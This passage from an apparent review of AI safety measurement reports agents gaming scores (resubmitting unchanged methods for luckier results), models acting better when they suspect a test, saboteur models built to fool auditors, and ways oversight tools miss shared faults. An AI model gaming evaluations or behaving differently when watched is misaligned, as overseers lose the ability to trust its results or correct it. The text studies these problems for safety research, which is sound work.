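A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that scored 0.9 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero, rather than the 0.6 an ordinary average would give.

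The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on exploiting flawed goals. The methods also reduced every failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so companies have good reason to use agents for this work even if the best people could match them.

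All ten failures already had benchmarks. For dangers without one, Chen and colleagues write, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against".

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones, which is harder to score. Ten researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

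The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these ratings on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test this small, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' failure looks fixable. They tended to favor whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on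 each proposal.

A deeper difficulty is that the human raters often disagreed. Before the discussions and filtering, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Agreement rose to 77% in the benchmark largely because it kept the clear cases. A model could master those and still be no help with proposals whose value experts dispute, where good judgment might be most useful.

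### Will automation widen the gap?

If automation speeds up scored work much more than unscored work, research on dangers without tests could fall further behind. Suppose developers are four years from a dangerous model at today's pace, and automation makes capabilities research four times as fast. They would then get there in one year. If automation makes unscored safety work only 1.5 times as fast, researchers would complete a year and a half's worth of it in that time, instead of the four years' worth they would have completed without automation. They would need about 2.7 times as many people to make up the difference, even if the new researchers were as productive as the current ones.

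Chen and colleagues similarly worry that safety could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days.

There is a reasonable case that the gap won't widen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so researchers must choose how to spend their time. If agents take over the scored work, people can spend more time on work that isn't scored. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the employer has given the measured task to a different worker. But managers may instead have people spend that time directing agents, because an hour of doing so now produces far more visible results than an hour of thinking about a vague problem.

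Agents can also help build new tests. In Anthropic's 2025 study, one agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers described to it, and in 88% of runs the test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it. Most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviors. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on methods for evaluating harder research. On this view, automating the work people can already score would expand what they can score.

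One part of research judgment may already have become measurable. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and interpret the results while a separate agent wrote the code, and measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same result as an expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though with only eight tasks the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37.

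This doesn't contradict the result from TASTE, because Sherburn gave the models a research problem and a way to score progress on it, while TASTE tested judgment about which problems and plans were worth pursuing. Models can become very good at finding efficient experiments without getting better at choosing what to investigate, and the second ability matters more for dangers nobody has defined.

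Relying on agents for unscored work also risks false assurance. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a model is safe, even if none is trying to deceive anyone. A post on the same argument, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that the agents' conclusions would depend on shared assumptions, methods and training. Ten studies that agree may therefore be much weaker evidence than they appear.

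People may struggle to catch such errors. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. In each run, agents produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The agents also tended to raise the score in ways that missed the point of the task.

The evidence so far suggests that the gap between scored and unscored work is widening. Agents can already do much of the scored work cheaply, but any help they might give with unscored work still depends on people specifying what to test and noticing when the result is wrong.

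### A model that behaves differently when it matters

To measure whether a model behaves differently when tested, researchers need two situations that differ only in whether the model believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simple version of this experiment. Models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, sometimes with an added sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the sentence lowered Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

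The comparison took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it produces a number that other people can check, the difference between the two rates. The difficulty is that the model may already suspect a test without being told. If it does so in a fraction *p* of the runs, and takes the shortcut at rate *u* when it thinks the task is real and *v* when it thinks it is a test, then

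measured difference = (1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)

Suppose the added sentence always convinces Fable 5.2, so *v* is 7%. Its rate when it believes the task is real then depends heavily on *p*:

| How often it already suspects a test | Shortcut rate when it thinks the task is real |
|---|---|
| Never | 34% |
| 25% of runs | 43% |
| 50% of runs | 61% |
| 70% of runs | 97% |

If a model always suspects a test, the measured difference is zero, the same as for a model that behaves consistently. A good measure therefore also needs an independent way to tell whether the model believes it is being tested.

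Anthropic has made some progress on this by examining models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated audit conversations and 32% of Opus 5's, Anthropic's readings of this activity indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to measure the effect is to suppress the awareness, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

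Others have tried to make tests more convincing. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes simulating a model's work inside an AI company. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training the model, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

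Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models that can tell when they are being tested, then checking whether auditors still catch them. That would show how often an audit misses a model that is deliberately behaving well. It wouldn't show what a model would do with a real chance to take control, but it would give some basis for judging how far to trust an audit that finds nothing wrong.

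### The slow loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that a test of one model can't detect and that doesn't require any model to deceive anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every step along the way looks sensible.

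Measuring human influence first requires defining it, perhaps as how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking proxies that are easier to observe, such as how much economic activity and popular culture comes from AI. These proxies are useful, but they can overstate or understate the loss of influence. For example, workers' share of income could fall while voters kept firm control of taxes and public spending. It could also stay level while managers and officials followed AI advice on almost everything.

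The easiest thing to count may be the least informative. An agency could report that officials had approved every decision its AI recommended, but the figure would be 100% whether they examined the recommendations or clicked through them. The agency could instead plant some bad recommendations and count how many the officials rejected. Like the hidden-goal audits, this test would use planted faults to measure how often people miss them. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans.

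An institution could also check whether it can still function without AI. A hospital might run one department without its AI scheduling system for a day each year and record what went wrong. Inspectors could verify that the exercise took place and compare results over time.

Measures like these work for one organization at a time, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when organizations depend on one another. Every company's staff might be able to overrule their AI but not dare to, because they would lose to competitors that followed their own AI's decisions. Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, but countries also copy and compete with one another, so the slower ones don't make a clean comparison. The effects might also take decades to appear, and by then people might have lost the power to act on the results. For a whole society, researchers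 could probably get only rough indicators in time to be useful.

### Protecting a new measure

Making a danger measurable also gives people something to optimize. An agency might plant bad recommendations among those from a company's AI to test whether its officials catch them. If the company found out, it could train the AI to help officials spot the planted recommendations without making the officials any more attentive to real errors. Researchers usually respond to this problem by keeping tests secret, changing them or using several at once.

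Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each failure and had the operating system block the agents' access to its data. This works best if nobody uses the withheld test to choose between methods. The best of 150 equally good methods will, on average, score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true level by luck. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, that method will look about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues did use the withheld scores to choose which methods to examine further, so they relied on a separate audit for the final check.

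Some agents exploited this kind of luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score.

Secrecy has drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check whether a withheld test is any good, and running the test may expose it. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have put the foundation's private questions at risk.

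Withholding the answers also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but only researchers who studied pilots showed that crews could misunderstand what the automation was doing. A secret set of harder autopilot tests would also have missed this problem.

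Changing the tests makes it harder to train for particular questions. But it also makes scores from different years difficult to compare, and a model that can recognize tests in general can still behave differently during them.

Some direct evidence supports using several measures. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, but it did when methods had to do well on three to five benchmarks. The benchmarks came from different sources and tested for each failure in different ways, so a method that exploited a quirk in one gained little on the others.

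Adding more measures helps less if they all tend to miss the same dangers. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study of *activation oracles*, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. A company that audits a model with tools built from that same model could therefore miss the faults they share, however many tools it uses. Building the tools from an unrelated model would help, but if that model belongs to a competitor, at least one company would have to share access to its model's internal activity.
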